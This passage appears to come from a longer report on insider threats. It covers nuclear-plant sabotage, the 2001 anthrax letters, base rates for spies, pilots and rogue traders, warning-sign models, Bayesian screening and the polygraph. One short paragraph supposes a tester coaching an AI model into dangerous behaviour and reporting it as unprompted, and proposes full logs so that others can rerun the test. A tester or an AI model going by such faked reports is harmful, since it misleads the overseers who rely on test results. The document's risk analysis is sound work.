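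Wilkinson, Kuykendall and Merrill did not try to cause a nuclear accident, but their access would have let them do more harm than they did. Wilkinson carried bombs to the reactor vessel, and someone with the same access who wanted to cause an accident could have waited until the plant was running.

### The anthrax letters

The most serious suspected case of someone causing harm as a demonstration comes from a laboratory. In September and October 2001, shortly after the attacks on New York and Washington, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died, including two postal workers in Washington, and 17 others fell ill.

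Bruce Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for about two decades at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He helped the FBI examine the powder from one of the anthrax letters, and years later the FBI came to believe that he had sent them. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case and published a summary of its evidence, which named Ivins as the only culprit. He never stood trial, so no defence lawyer tested this evidence in court.

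The scientific part of the case began with four genetic mutations in the anthrax from the letters. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the same strain from laboratories and found all four mutations in only eight. All eight came from one flask of spores, which Ivins had made and looked after. Other people at Fort Detrick, and at a laboratory in Ohio that had received some of the spores, could also have used them, but the FBI said it had investigated and ruled out these people.

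Ivins had also spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory on the nights before each set of letters was posted, and investigators said he could not give a good reason. In April 2002 he gave the FBI a sample, supposedly from the flask, that lacked the mutations, and prosecutors accused him of trying to mislead investigators. But he had submitted another sample two months earlier, and an outside scientist's duplicate of it turned out to contain the mutations. This suggests that the April sample was not representative, but it is also odd that a guilty man would have handed over a genuine sample first.

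In 2011 a National Research Council committee reviewed the science and found the evidence from the flask consistent with the FBI's theory but weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture. The spores in the letters had also not come straight from the flask, because somebody had grown at least one new batch. The committee said the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, and it was not asked to decide whether Ivins was guilty. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office also criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests.

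Some of Ivins's former colleagues did not believe he had done it. Henry Heine, a microbiologist who had worked with him, told the committee in 2010 that making so many spores with the institute's equipment would have taken at least a year of intensive work. The FBI had also wrongly suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, for years, and in 2008 the government agreed to pay him about $5.8 million. The evidence against Ivins is much stronger than the evidence against Hatfill was, but it is circumstantial, and investigators found no trace of the spores in his home or car.

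Whether or not he sent the letters, he was a worrying person to have in that job. Bunn and Sagan say that therapists had considered him highly dangerous but nobody reviewed their records, and that nobody acted when his subordinates said they were afraid of him.

The Justice Department suggested that Ivins had wanted to save his life's work on the anthrax vaccine. Manufacturing problems and complaints about the vaccine's safety had made him fear for the programme. After the letters, the government wanted the vaccine badly, and in 2003 he received an award for helping to get it back into production. The first letters told their readers to take penicillin, and the later ones said that they contained anthrax. These warnings would fit a sender who cared more about causing alarm than about killing, but that could also describe a terrorist. Ivins never confessed, so the motive is less certain than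 the evidence from the flask.

### If somebody stages a danger to prove it is real

If the Justice Department was right about Ivins, the attack that did most to convince Americans of the danger of biological terrorism came from a man whose job was to protect them from it. The attack would show that an expert with access to a military laboratory could make and post anthrax, but it would provide very little evidence about whether an outside terrorist group could do the same. A staged attack is good evidence only of what the person who staged it could do. Similarly, Kuykendall and Merrill showed that employees could easily get at the fuel, but not that the plant had the safety problems they complained about.

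Governments and companies decide how much to spend on a danger partly by looking at past incidents. After the 2001 anthrax attacks, American spending on biodefence rose sharply, and many more laboratories began to work with dangerous germs. If the culprit was an insider, some of that response made the problem worse by giving more people the kind of access he had used.

People who work on safety may also find it easier than most to justify such an act. Someone who believes that a disaster is coming and that nobody is listening may think a small harm now would prevent a much greater one later. If his funding depends on people taking the threat seriously, he also has a selfish motive, and he may not be able to tell the two motives apart. A check for foreign contacts or debts wouldn't find him, and he might seem unusually dedicated.

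Staged incidents also hurt honest people. Anyone who reports a danger may be suspected of causing it, which gives a manager who wants to ignore the report an excuse. The best protection is an investigation by someone with no stake in the result, which excludes both the person who raised the alarm and a company that would prefer to blame him.

In an authorised security test, the owner agrees beforehand, somebody limits the possible damage, and the tester reports what he did. If Oleg Savchuk really put a virus into the Ignalina computers to show that they were vulnerable, he did it without permission, though a plant might have paid a specialist to do the same thing safely.

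A person who tests AI models could do something similar by coaching a model into dangerous behaviour and reporting that the behaviour was unprompted. This should be easier to expose than an anthrax letter if the tester has to hand over the model version, the instructions and the complete log, because someone else can then rerun the test and see whether the behaviour happens again.

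## How often trusted operators do serious harm

How much to spend on guarding against another Nick Leeson or Andreas Lubitz depends partly on how often trusted operators do serious harm. For spies and airline pilots, the rate is about one known case per million people per year, give or take a factor of three. This figure depends heavily on whom and what one counts.

### From cases to a rate

Suppose a supermarket chain employed 500 cashiers for ten years and caught two of them stealing. They worked 5,000 cashier-years between them, so the rate is two in 5,000, or 0.0004 per cashier per year. In general, with k known cases among N people over T years, the rate is

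r = k / (N × T)

This rate gives the chance of trouble in another group, if N and T now describe that group. A smaller chain that employs 100 cashiers for five years should expect 0.0004 × 100 × 5 = 0.2 thieves. If one cashier's decision to steal has no effect on another's, the chance of no thieves at all is e^(−rNT), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − e^(−rNT)

which is 18 per cent for the smaller chain. When the expected number is very small, the two figures are almost the same, so an expected 0.01 thieves means a 1 per cent chance of having one.

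A shop that has never caught a thief can't conclude that its rate is zero, but it can estimate an upper limit. The usual limit is the rate r at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance, so e^(−rNT) = 0.05 for N cashiers over T years. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit is roughly 3 / (N × T). A shop with 30 cashiers and ten clean years can rule out only rates above 3/300, or 1 per cent a year. That limit is 25 times the rate at the chain, so ten clean years in a small organisation are weak evidence that its rate is low.

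### Spies with security clearances

The best-documented trusted operators are Americans with a security clearance, whom the government has vetted and allowed to see secrets. The Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, set up after the arrest of the naval spy John Walker, keeps a database of Americans who spied. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, analyses 209 people who began spying in that period.

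Courts convicted most of the 209, but some defected or died before a trial, and some tried to spy and failed. The list also includes people who leaked to the press, broke export laws or stole trade secrets. Many were not trusted operators, and some had jobs that involved no secrets, such as a pizza parlour clerk and a taekwondo instructor. By Herbig's figures, 62 had no clearance when they began, and a third of those relied on an accomplice who had one. The clearance status of nine others is unknown. That leaves 138 people who had a clearance when they started to spy or leak. The total would be 159 if it included the nine and a dozen people who used documents or memories from a clearance they had lost.

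The number of people with clearances is harder to establish, because the government has published regular totals only since about 2010. It counted about 5.1 million in 2013 and 4.2 million in 2015, and there were roughly 4 million in the mid-1980s. Records for earlier decades are incomplete. A reasonable guess for the average over the 69 years is 3 million, though the true figure is probably between 2 million and 4.5 million. With 3 million, the rate is 138 / (3 million × 69), or about 0.7 per million cleared people per year. Less likely combinations of numerator and denominator give rates from 0.4 to 1.2.

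A cruder calculation gives a similar result. More than 20 million people have probably held a clearance since the Second World War, and about one in 145,000 is known to have spied or leaked. If the average person kept a clearance for ten years, the rate is again about 0.7 per million clearance holders per year.

Even at this low rate, a large agency with 20,000 cleared employees should expect 0.42 known cases in 30 years, which means about a one in three chance of at least one.

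The rate has also changed over time. Fifty of the 138 began in the 1980s, or about 1.2 per million clearances a year if there were 4 million clearances. From 1990 to 2015, 37 began, or about 0.4 per million a year if the average was 3.5 million clearances. Herbig attributes much of the 1980s surge to young servicemen, often with only a high school education, who were frequently unsuccessful as spies. Anyone who uses the average for the whole period to predict the next ten years assumes that no similar change will occur.

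Spies also violate the assumption that cases are independent, because some recruit others. Marta Velazquez, who later worked as a lawyer for several government agencies, met Ana Montes when both were students in Washington and recruited her for Cuban intelligence. Walker ran a spy ring. When cases cluster like this, more organisations have no spies than the formula predicts, and a few have several.

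### Pilots who crashed on purpose

The numerator for pilots is four, the number of airliner crashes since 1980 that investigators have attributed to a pilot's deliberate actions (Japan Airlines, Royal Air Maroc, LAM and Germanwings). Even four may be too many, because the Japanese captain may have been too ill to understand what he was doing. Five more cases are disputed or unexplained: SilkAir, EgyptAir, China Eastern, Air India, and Malaysia Airlines flight 370, which vanished in 2014.

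There were about 290,000 active airline pilots in the world in 2017 and far fewer in 1980, which suggests about 10 million pilot-years from 1980 to the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 7 to 13 million. Four crashes in 10 million pilot-years is 0.4 per million. The rate could be as low as 0.3, or as high as 1.3 if pilots deliberately caused all nine crashes and there were only 7 million pilot-years.

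The rate also depends on the period chosen. The BEA searched from 1980 to 2015 because of the Germanwings crash, and a period that ends with a disaster makes disasters look more frequent than they are. Stopping in 2015 would raise the rate from 0.4 to nearly 0.6, because investigators have not officially attributed any crash in the following ten years to an airline pilot who meant to cause it.

With only four events, the true rate could be a quarter of the observed rate or two and a half times as high, and four crashes would still not be surprising. A single airline's record is even less informative. If an airline with 5,000 pilots has had no deliberate crash in 20 years, the upper limit on its rate is 3 per 100,000 pilot-years, or 30 per million, which is 75 times the worldwide estimate.

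### Sabotage at nuclear plants

Sabotage is easier to count per reactor than per worker because governments keep good records of reactors. The NRC study that Bunn and Sagan cite includes 32 possibly deliberate acts from 1974 to 1980, when US reactors ran for about 450 reactor-years. Including the construction sites in the study would roughly double that total, so the rate was between 3 and 7 acts per 100 reactor-years. If 1,000 workers typically had access to each reactor, which is a rough guess, that is 30 to 70 acts per million workers per year.

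The rate for serious sabotage is much lower. The bombing at Koeberg delayed a reactor's opening, and the drained turbine at Doel put a reactor out of action, each for months. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years since the 1950s, so these two cases give a rate of one per 10,000 reactor-years. With 1,000 workers per reactor, that is about 0.1 per million workers per year. This is a minimum, because other serious cases may never have become public. Strictly speaking, Koeberg does not belong in the count, because it had not yet started up.

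No insider is known to have caused a large release of radiation from a power reactor in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation. By the rule for clean records, the true rate is probably below 3/20,000, or 1.5 per 10,000 reactor-years. The world has more than 400 reactors, so a rate at that limit would mean one such release about every 16 years, and the seventy-year record alone can't rule that out. The design of the plants gives better grounds for confidence, because one person would have to defeat several independent safety systems.

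### Why rogue traders have no rate

Since 1995, at least five traders have each lost more than a billion dollars through unauthorised trading: Leeson, Jérôme Kerviel, Kweku Adoboli, Toshihide Iguchi of Daiwa Bank and Yasuo Hamanaka of the Sumitomo Corporation. That is about one every six years, but there is no good estimate of how many people could have done the same.

The rate of such losses is hard to estimate because it is unclear how many people could secretly lose a billion dollars. The American brokers' regulator, FINRA, registers more than 600,000 people, but most of them sell investments to customers and could not build up a large hidden position. Banks' own lists of traders would be a better basis, but banks do not publish comparable ones. The rate would be about 3 per million a year if 50,000 people worldwide could do this, and 0.5 per million if 300,000 could, but there is no real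 evidence for either headcount.

Under the international Basel rules, banks record their operational losses under seven types. One of these, internal fraud, includes "unauthorised activity", which covers trades a person deliberately did not report and positions he deliberately mispriced. ORX, an industry association, also pools anonymous reports from its member banks of losses above €20,000. A bank can use such data to estimate how many losses of a given size to expect in a year, which it needs to know to decide how much capital to hold. But the data give rates per bank or per pound of income, and don't measure the chance that a particular trader will cheat.

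### The rates side by side

Where there are enough cases, the ranges below mainly reflect uncertainty about whom to count. For FBI agents and serious sabotage, where there are too few cases, the ranges show how much chance alone could have distorted the result. The denominators are estimates for every group except the nuclear-weapons personnel.

| Group and event | Known cases | Exposure | Rate per year | Plausible range | Where the cases or exposure come from |
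|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared Americans who spied or leaked, 1947–2015 | 138 | About 210 million person-years | 0.7 per million people | 0.4 to 1.2 | Herbig |
| The same, with Top Secret clearance or higher | 95 | About 70 million person-years | 1.4 per million people | 1 to 3 | Herbig |
| FBI special agents convicted of spying, 1947–2015 | 3 | About 550,000 person-years | 5 per million people | 1 to 16 | Court convictions |
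| Airline pilots who crashed on purpose, 1980–2025 | 4, plus 5 disputed or unexplained | About 10 million pilot-years | 0.4 per million pilots | 0.3 to 1.3 | BEA and other accident investigators |
| Possibly deliberate damage at American nuclear sites, 1974–1980 | 32 | 450 to 1,000 reactor-years | About 5 per 100 reactors | 3 to 7 | NRC study in Bunn and Sagan |
| Serious sabotage at nuclear plants worldwide | 2 | About 20,000 reactor-years | 1 per 10,000 reactors | 0.1 to 4 | Bunn and Sagan; Belgian regulator |
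| Large radiation release caused by an insider at a power reactor | 0 | About 20,000 reactor-years | None observed | Below 1.5 per 10,000 reactors | No known case |
| Rogue-trading losses above $1 billion, 1995–2025 | 5 | Unknown | No usable rate | | Public cases |
| Unauthorised use of an American nuclear weapon by certified personnel, 1975–1990 | 0 | 1.65 million person-years | None observed | Below 1.8 per million people | Exposure from Abrams |
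| Removals from American nuclear-weapons duty, 1975–1990 | About 66,000 | 1.65 million person-years | 40,000 per million people | 26,000 to 50,000 | Abrams |

The rates for spies and pilots are similar, but this may be a coincidence, since both denominators are guesses. The table also doesn't show how much harm each case did, which can range from a failed spy harming only himself to a co-pilot killing everyone on board within minutes.

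### Spies whom nobody has caught yet

Herbig says there are undoubtedly more spies than those publicly known. Her research centre's count of American spies rose from 117 in 1992 to 150 in 2002, 173 in 2008 and 209 in 2015. Some of those added later had started spying decades earlier. Velazquez, for instance, became a Cuban agent in 1983, but the FBI did not unseal the charges against her until 2013. So the rate since 1990 may look low partly because some spies had not yet been caught by 2015.

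The number of people active at a given moment is roughly the number who turn each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay hidden. Herbig's 138 cases over 69 years come to two a year. If those people stayed hidden for five years on average, about ten were active on a typical day.

But averages hide how widely spies vary in how long they go uncaught. In Herbig's most recent group, a quarter were intercepted before they could pass on anything. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for about 30 years. Suppose that each year one person starts spying who lasts six months, and another who lasts ten years. At any given time there will be about ten and a half active spies, and ten of them will be the long-lasting kind. An organisation that assumes its current spies resemble the ones it has caught will therefore underestimate how careful they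 are.

Spies who are never caught affect this calculation even more. If one more person every two years began spying, continued for 20 years and then retired undetected, the true number of people who turn would rise only from 2 to 2.5 a year, but the number active at any time would almost double, from about ten to about twenty. Nobody knows how many such people there are, so the figures in the table are best read as minimum rates.

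Misconduct is easier to detect in some classes of operator than in others. Nobody can hide an airliner crash, although its cause may stay in dispute. Damage to a nuclear plant's standby equipment can pass for wear, and a rogue trader whose unauthorized trades make money leaves no loss to investigate.

### Whom to count, and what counts as harm

A base rate can be severalfold different for a narrower group. Ninety-five of Herbig's 138 cleared offenders held a Top Secret clearance or higher, but only about a third of all cleared people did in 2015. If that share was the same throughout the period studied, people with those clearances offended at a rate of about 1.4 per million a year, against 0.3 for people with lower clearances. People with more valuable secrets may be more tempted to sell them, foreign services may pursue those people harder, and investigators may look harder for leaks of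 those secrets.

Three FBI special agents have been convicted of spying: Hanssen, Earl Pitts and Richard Miller. If the bureau had about 8,000 agents on average from 1947 to 2015, the rate was about 5 per million agents a year, seven times the rate for all cleared people. An agency that wants to know the risk from its own spy-catchers might reasonably prefer this figure. But with only three cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 to 16 per million. Narrowing the class further, for example to the few officers who had Hanssen's job, would give a very high rate, but only because someone chose the class after learning that he had spied.

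Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, describes killings that show the danger of choosing a class in this way. In July 1989 Tommy Metcalf, a missile technician on an American nuclear submarine, murdered an elderly couple. The following January Shyam Drizpaul, a missile technician on another submarine, killed three people and then himself. Both men belonged to the Bangor submarine base in Washington State and were among the 1,024 people there certified to work with nuclear weapons. Two killers among 1,024 people within a year is a rate of about 2,000 per million. But the whole American programme had about 77,000 certified people in 1989, and two killers among them would be a rate of 26 per million. Abrams says there had been similar breakdowns at other weapons facilities, so the overall rate was higher than that. Bangor attracted attention because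 of the killings, so its rate is a poor guide to the risk at other bases.

For a new group, it is sensible to choose the reference class before looking at the cases, and to make it as narrow as possible while keeping enough cases for an estimate. Calculating the rate for both a broader and a narrower class also helps, because the difference shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of class.

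Disputed cases cause a similar problem. One method is to weight each case by how likely it seems. If each of the five disputed or unexplained crashes had an even chance of being deliberate, they would count as 2.5, making 6.5 in all and raising the pilots' rate from 0.4 to about 0.65 per million. This is better than a yes or no decision because it includes the doubt in the calculation, but the probabilities are still a matter of judgment. In a class with only one suspected case, such as the anthrax letters, the whole estimate depends on that case. The rate is zero if one rejects the accusation against Bruce Ivins, which never reached a court.

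The numerator may also mix trivial acts with disasters. In the table, a soldier who was arrested before he could sell one document counts as much as Aldrich Ames. If one in ten of Herbig's cleared offenders did damage on the scale of Ames or Hanssen, the rate for damage that serious would be about 0.07 per million a year, compared with 0.7 for all of them. In the nuclear figures, possibly deliberate damage of any kind was several hundred times as common per reactor as serious sabotage. A planner should use a rate for the kind of harm they are worried about, because a rate that consists mostly of minor offences overstates the risk of catastrophe, and the rate for catastrophes understates the risk of petty theft.

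### Removals from nuclear-weapons duty

The highest rate in the table is for removals from nuclear weapons duty, not for harm. The American armed forces certify the people who guard, maintain and launch nuclear weapons under a Personnel Reliability Program. They check each candidate's background, medical history and service record, and remove people whose reliability comes into doubt. According to Abrams's yearly figures, commanders removed about 66,000 people from 1975 to 1990, an average of 4 per cent of certified staff per year. The annual rate ranged from 2.6 to 5 per cent.

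Four per cent is 40,000 per million, tens of thousands of times the rate of known spying among cleared Americans. Commanders removed people for anything that might make them unreliable, long before they did any harm, so the gap does not mean that the people who handled nuclear weapons were exceptionally disloyal. According to Abrams, 30 per cent of removals were for drug abuse, 20 per cent for mental, physical or character traits, 16 per cent for serious offences or contempt for the law, 15 per cent for poor attitude, 11 per cent for alcohol abuse and 8 per cent for negligence.

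These problems are common in any large group of young people, and many military recruits had them. *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986) cites an estimate that three in every 1,000 members of the armed forces develop a psychosis each year. That is 3,000 per million from psychosis alone, and almost none of these people would have tried to misuse a weapon.

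The removal rate also depends on how hard the authorities look. It fell from nearly 5 per cent in 1983 to about 3 per cent by the end of the decade. Abrams puts most of this down to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the forces introduced in 1981, which reduced drug use among servicemen. He considered whether monitoring had become more lax, but found no evidence that it had. If a drugs policy can lower the rate this much, the rate does not measure how many people would betray their post.

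The nuclear forces removed 1,900 people as unreliable in 1990. Abrams concluded that the forces contained at least that many unstable people at any one time, but this holds only if commanders took a year or more on average to notice that somebody had become unreliable. If they took three months, about 475 such people would be at work at a given time, and if they took two years, there would be 3,800. Abrams also counted as unstable many people who were removed for a poor attitude.

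None of the certified people detonated or launched a nuclear weapon without authority in those 16 years. With no cases in 1.65 million person-years, the upper limit on the rate is about 1.8 per million people a year. This is one of the few clean records with a reliable count of person-years, but it is too short to rule out a rate as high as those for spies and pilots. With about 66,500 people in the programme, as in 1990, a rate at the upper limit would mean one unauthorised use about every eight years. The weapons' locks and the rule that two people must act together also help to explain the clean record, so it doesn't show how many of the staff would have misused a weapon if they could.

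The programme is much smaller now. At the end of 2016 it had 10,603 certified people, and a separate Air Force programme covered another 36,464 security staff, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) by GAO, Congress's auditors. The grounds for suspension or removal still include medical problems, unpaid debts, unexplained wealth, misuse of drugs or alcohol and security violations (a recent edition of the rules is the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)*, 2024). The removal rates of the 1970s and 1980s may no longer apply, because the people, the drug tests and the grounds for removal have all changed, but they give an idea of how many people a strict programme may have to remove. At 3 per cent a year, an organisation with 1,000 people in sensitive posts would remove 30 a year, while at the rate for cleared Americans it would expect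 one known spy about every 1,400 years.

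## Warning signs and what they can predict

Commanders who remove people from nuclear-weapons duty act on warning signs such as debts, drinking or a bad attitude. A warning sign can be observed before the harm and is more common among people who go on to do harm than among others. Researchers have found such signs in the histories of most insiders they have studied. Employers might still have been unable to identify those people beforehand, because many of their innocent colleagues also had debts or a bad attitude.

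### Saboteurs whom colleagues had noticed

The best evidence that warning signs exist comes from cases of people who sabotaged their employers' computers. The US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, which studies computer security, collected about 150 cases in which insiders committed computer crimes against American banks, telecoms companies, public bodies and other essential services between 1996 and 2002. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined the 49 cases in which the insider mainly wanted to damage the organisation or hurt a particular person.

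A system administrator at a defence manufacturer was angry that his role had shrunk. He moved the company's production software onto a single server and bullied a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. The company dismissed him for abusing his coworkers, and a program he had planted then deleted the software. The company estimated the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

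*The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) re-examines 30 of the 49 cases. In 29 of the 30, supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behaviour before the attack. Most of the 30 saboteurs had also left technical traces that their employers missed, such as downloaded hacking tools or secret accounts. Across all 49 cases, 92 per cent of the saboteurs acted after a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute, and 84 per cent wanted revenge.

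These figures depend on how the researchers found their cases. Keeney and colleagues searched news reports, court databases and the Secret Service's own investigations, so they would have missed a saboteur whose company quietly got rid of him. Moore and colleagues then kept the 30 cases whose files had enough information to show how each one developed. In the full set of 49, 80 per cent of the saboteurs had drawn notice. If 29 of the 30 with good files had, only about half of the other 19 had. Those 19 may have behaved better, or investigators may have known less about them.

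"Worrying behaviour" is also a very broad category, covering lateness, mood swings, poor work, dress code breaches and bad personal hygiene as well as drug use and violence. Neither team examined employees who had not committed sabotage, so their figures can't show how many of them were also late or quarrelsome. Moore and colleagues say nobody can confidently generalise from their comparison of cases to insiders at large.

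More specific signs were much rarer. In 37 per cent of the 49 cases somebody could have noticed the planning, and in 31 per cent another person knew something about the insider's plans or activities. Only 20 per cent of the saboteurs had made a direct threat, nearly always to someone other than the target. A threat is much stronger evidence of sabotage than lateness, because few innocent people make one, but an employer who waited for threats would miss four saboteurs in five.

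Many of these people were no longer trusted operators when they attacked: 59 per cent had already left the organisation, and only 43 per cent still had authorised access. In about a quarter of the cases, the employer had forgotten to close a former employee's account. A recent dismissal is therefore a useful warning sign, and closing the account is an easy remedy, but neither helps with an overseer who is still employed and seems content.

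Other insider crimes can develop without a grudge, for example when a criminal gang pays an employee. Cappelli, Moore and colleagues (2009), in *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, found that outsiders had recruited half of the insiders who stole or altered information for money.

### The critical path

In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in the CIA's journal in 2015, Shaw and Sellers describe four steps by which a trusted employee may come to harm his employer. Theirs is the best-known account of how the warning signs fit together.

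- He has a predisposition, such as an addiction, a mental illness that affects his judgment, a difficult personality, a history of breaking rules, or friends with hostile interests.
- He comes under stress, perhaps from debt, a bereavement or a poor appraisal.
- He starts to behave in ways that worry people, for instance by quarrelling, breaking security rules or hiding foreign travel.
- His employer responds badly, either by ignoring the behaviour or by handling it in a way that makes him angrier.

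These factors accumulate in roughly this order, and the risk rises as they do. Shaw and Sellers stress that only a small minority of people with the predispositions ever act on them, and that good management or other help can keep someone from doing so. Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian employee convicted of espionage, said that he did most of his spying during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer, not long after his mother's sudden death. Many people go through similar losses without becoming spies.

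The fourth step makes the employer part of the cause. Shaw and Sellers mention a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and later hacked the company. He said afterwards that the security staff had humiliated him. Moore and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which an employer punishes bad behaviour, the punishment deepens the employee's grievance, and his behaviour gets worse. They also describe a "trust trap", in which a manager who trusts his staff monitors them less, finds fewer warning signs, and so trusts them more.

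The evidence for the model consists mainly of figures about people who were caught. In one study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. In another, 92 per cent of offenders had experienced at least one bad event at work before they passed on secrets. Drinking problems probably help to distinguish spies from other people, since most people don't have one. Bad events at work may help very little, because the study counted poor appraisals, stressful workplaces and difficulties with colleagues, and nearly everybody experiences one of these over several years.

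Some of the numbers also conflict. Shaw and Sellers write that dismissed employees carried out more than 80 per cent of sabotage against essential computer systems. In the cases that Keeney and colleagues studied, 59 per cent of the saboteurs were former employees, and only roughly a third of all the saboteurs had been fired or laid off.

Attempts to test the model have not settled whether it can predict anything. In *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, a 2019 study for the Pentagon, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues considered whether psychologists should screen every applicant for the predispositions in the model's first step. They found solid evidence that these traits are related to insider attacks, but much of it came from case studies or assessments made afterwards. Eric Lang, the director of the research centre that published their work, called the model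 a description, not a prediction. Baweja and colleagues concluded that screening everyone would be premature, partly because of the cost and because applicants would give false answers. They recommended starting with the highest-risk posts and reassessing people if colleagues reported a concern, since a person's risk changes over time.

The model's developers have since turned it into a numerical score. In a pilot test, people with no known problems scored 14.8 on average, people referred for investigation scored 27.0, and known offenders scored 51.7. The groups rank as expected, but the offenders' scores came from old case files, and investigators look much harder for debts and drinking when they already know that someone is a spy. The averages also don't show how many innocent people had high scores. The developers, who are paid to train people to use the score, call these results preliminary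 and accept that it might miss a quiet offender like Ana Montes.

The model still needs better tests, but methods for detecting insider risk have often drawn on it since 2015, according to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Better tests would need data that employers rarely share. Liang, Biros and Luse (2016) gathered 133 cases for *An Empirical Validation of Malicious Insider Characteristics* and note that most earlier studies relied on a small number of cases.

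### Why most people who show a sign are innocent

Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is a threat, that 97 per cent of threats show a certain sign, and that 5 per cent of everyone else shows it too. Few real signs would be this accurate. In a population of a million, the numbers would be as follows.

| | Threats | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the sign | 97 | 49,995 | 50,092 |
| Do not show it | 3 | 949,905 | 949,908 |
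| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 50,092 people who show the sign, 97 are threats, or about 1 in 500. The other 49,995 are false positives, innocent people whom the sign marks as suspect. The general formula is Bayes' rule, which for a threat T and a sign S is

P(T given S) = P(S given T) × P(T) / [P(S given T) × P(T) + P(S given not T) × P(not T)]

Somebody who shows the sign is about 19 times as likely to be a threat as a person chosen at random, but the chance is still small because very few people are threats.

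The share of innocent people who show the sign matters far more than the 97 per cent figure. If only 80 per cent of threats showed the sign, about 1 in 630 of the people who showed it would be a threat, which is not much worse than 1 in 500. The studies of sabotage did not measure how many innocent people show the sign. Five per cent is an assumption, and it is probably too low for a sign that includes lateness and bad moods. If 30 per cent of innocent employees showed it, only about 1 in 3,100 of the people who showed it would be a threat.

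Real threats may also be rarer than 1 in 10,000. By the rough estimate for Americans with security clearances, about ten in three million might be active, undiscovered spies at a given time. A sign as good as the one in the table would then flag nine or ten spies and about 150,000 innocent people, or roughly 15,000 innocent people for each spy.

In a small organisation, usually nobody who shows the sign will be dangerous. An AI company with 1,000 people in sensitive posts would find the sign in about 50 of them. If 1 person in 10,000 is a threat, there is a 90 per cent chance that the company employs none, in which case all 50 are innocent.

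Combining signs helps a great deal if they are independent. If a second sign were as good as the first, 1 in 28 people who showed both would be a threat. With a third such sign, the share would be over 40 per cent. But signs often share a cause. A divorce, for example, may lead a man to drink more, arrive late and quarrel with his manager. Anyone who counts these as three independent signs will badly overestimate the risk he poses.

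### The polygraph

The same arithmetic applies to polygraph screening. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 report by a committee of America's National Academies, works through a hypothetical example of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. An examiner who treats even a weak reaction as suspicious will catch more spies, but will also flag more innocent people, than one who counts only strong reactions.

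| Setting | Spies who fail the test | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that a person who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | About 1 in 200 |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 | About 1 in 20 |

With the strict setting, an agency would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight of the ten spies. The lenient setting flags far fewer people, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their jobs. Passing the lenient test is almost no evidence of loyalty, because it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,240.

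The example favors the polygraph, because one spy per 1,000 employees is hundreds of times the rough estimate for Americans with security clearances. The committee also thought the test would almost certainly be less accurate for screening a workforce than for questioning suspects about a known crime, because screening questions are vaguer.

After Aldrich Ames's arrest, senior FBI managers refused random polygraph tests, largely because they feared false positives. Their concern was reasonable, but the tests may still be useful, because some spies may give up or confess if they believe the machine works. This could happen even if the machine were poor at telling liars from honest people, as long as employees didn't know how poor it was.

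### Signs that people saw and did not report

Some signs are rare enough among innocent people to justify immediate action, and organisations still miss them. On 5 November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood, a base in Texas. A court martial convicted him in 2013. For years before the shooting, he had defended suicide bombers and Osama bin Laden in front of colleagues and superiors at Walter Reed, the Army hospital in Washington where he worked. He had also exchanged emails with a man the FBI knew to be a foreign terrorist, whom the press identified as the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki.

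Bunn and Sagan, relying on an account by the political scientist Amy Zegart, give several reasons why nobody stopped Hasan. Removing an officer as a security risk was slow and laborious, and the Army needed psychiatrists. Hasan was also about to move to Fort Hood, so officers at Walter Reed who did nothing would soon be rid of him. When a poor performer got good reviews so that another command would take him, soldiers said he was "packaged for export".

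The Army kept two sets of files on each officer. The local base kept the detailed one and destroyed it when the officer moved on. The other contained formal evaluations, made up mostly of yes-or-no answers and a judgment on promotion. The Army was short of middle-ranking officers, so superiors were under pressure not to give bad marks. Hasan's evaluations were all positive, although he was very poor at his job. At least some officers also feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination. They could have reported what he said and how badly he worked without mentioning his religion, but they may not have trusted others to see that the complaint was about his conduct.

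The flattering evaluations then misled the investigators. An FBI-led task force in San Diego had found the emails and wanted an inquiry, but the case belonged to the task force in Washington. A junior Defense Department official there read Hasan's evaluations, some of which praised his interest in Islamic extremism as research, and decided that the emails were research too. Nobody interviewed Hasan, spoke to his colleagues or looked at the local file. Neither office was watching his later emails, because each thought the other was.

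Sharif Mobley's case is less clear. Between 2002 and 2008 he did maintenance work and carried supplies at five American nuclear plants, where he could move around without an escort outside the vital areas. According to the NRC, he called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told members of his union to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of his fellow union members did. In March 2010 Yemeni authorities arrested him for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, and he allegedly shot a guard while trying to escape.

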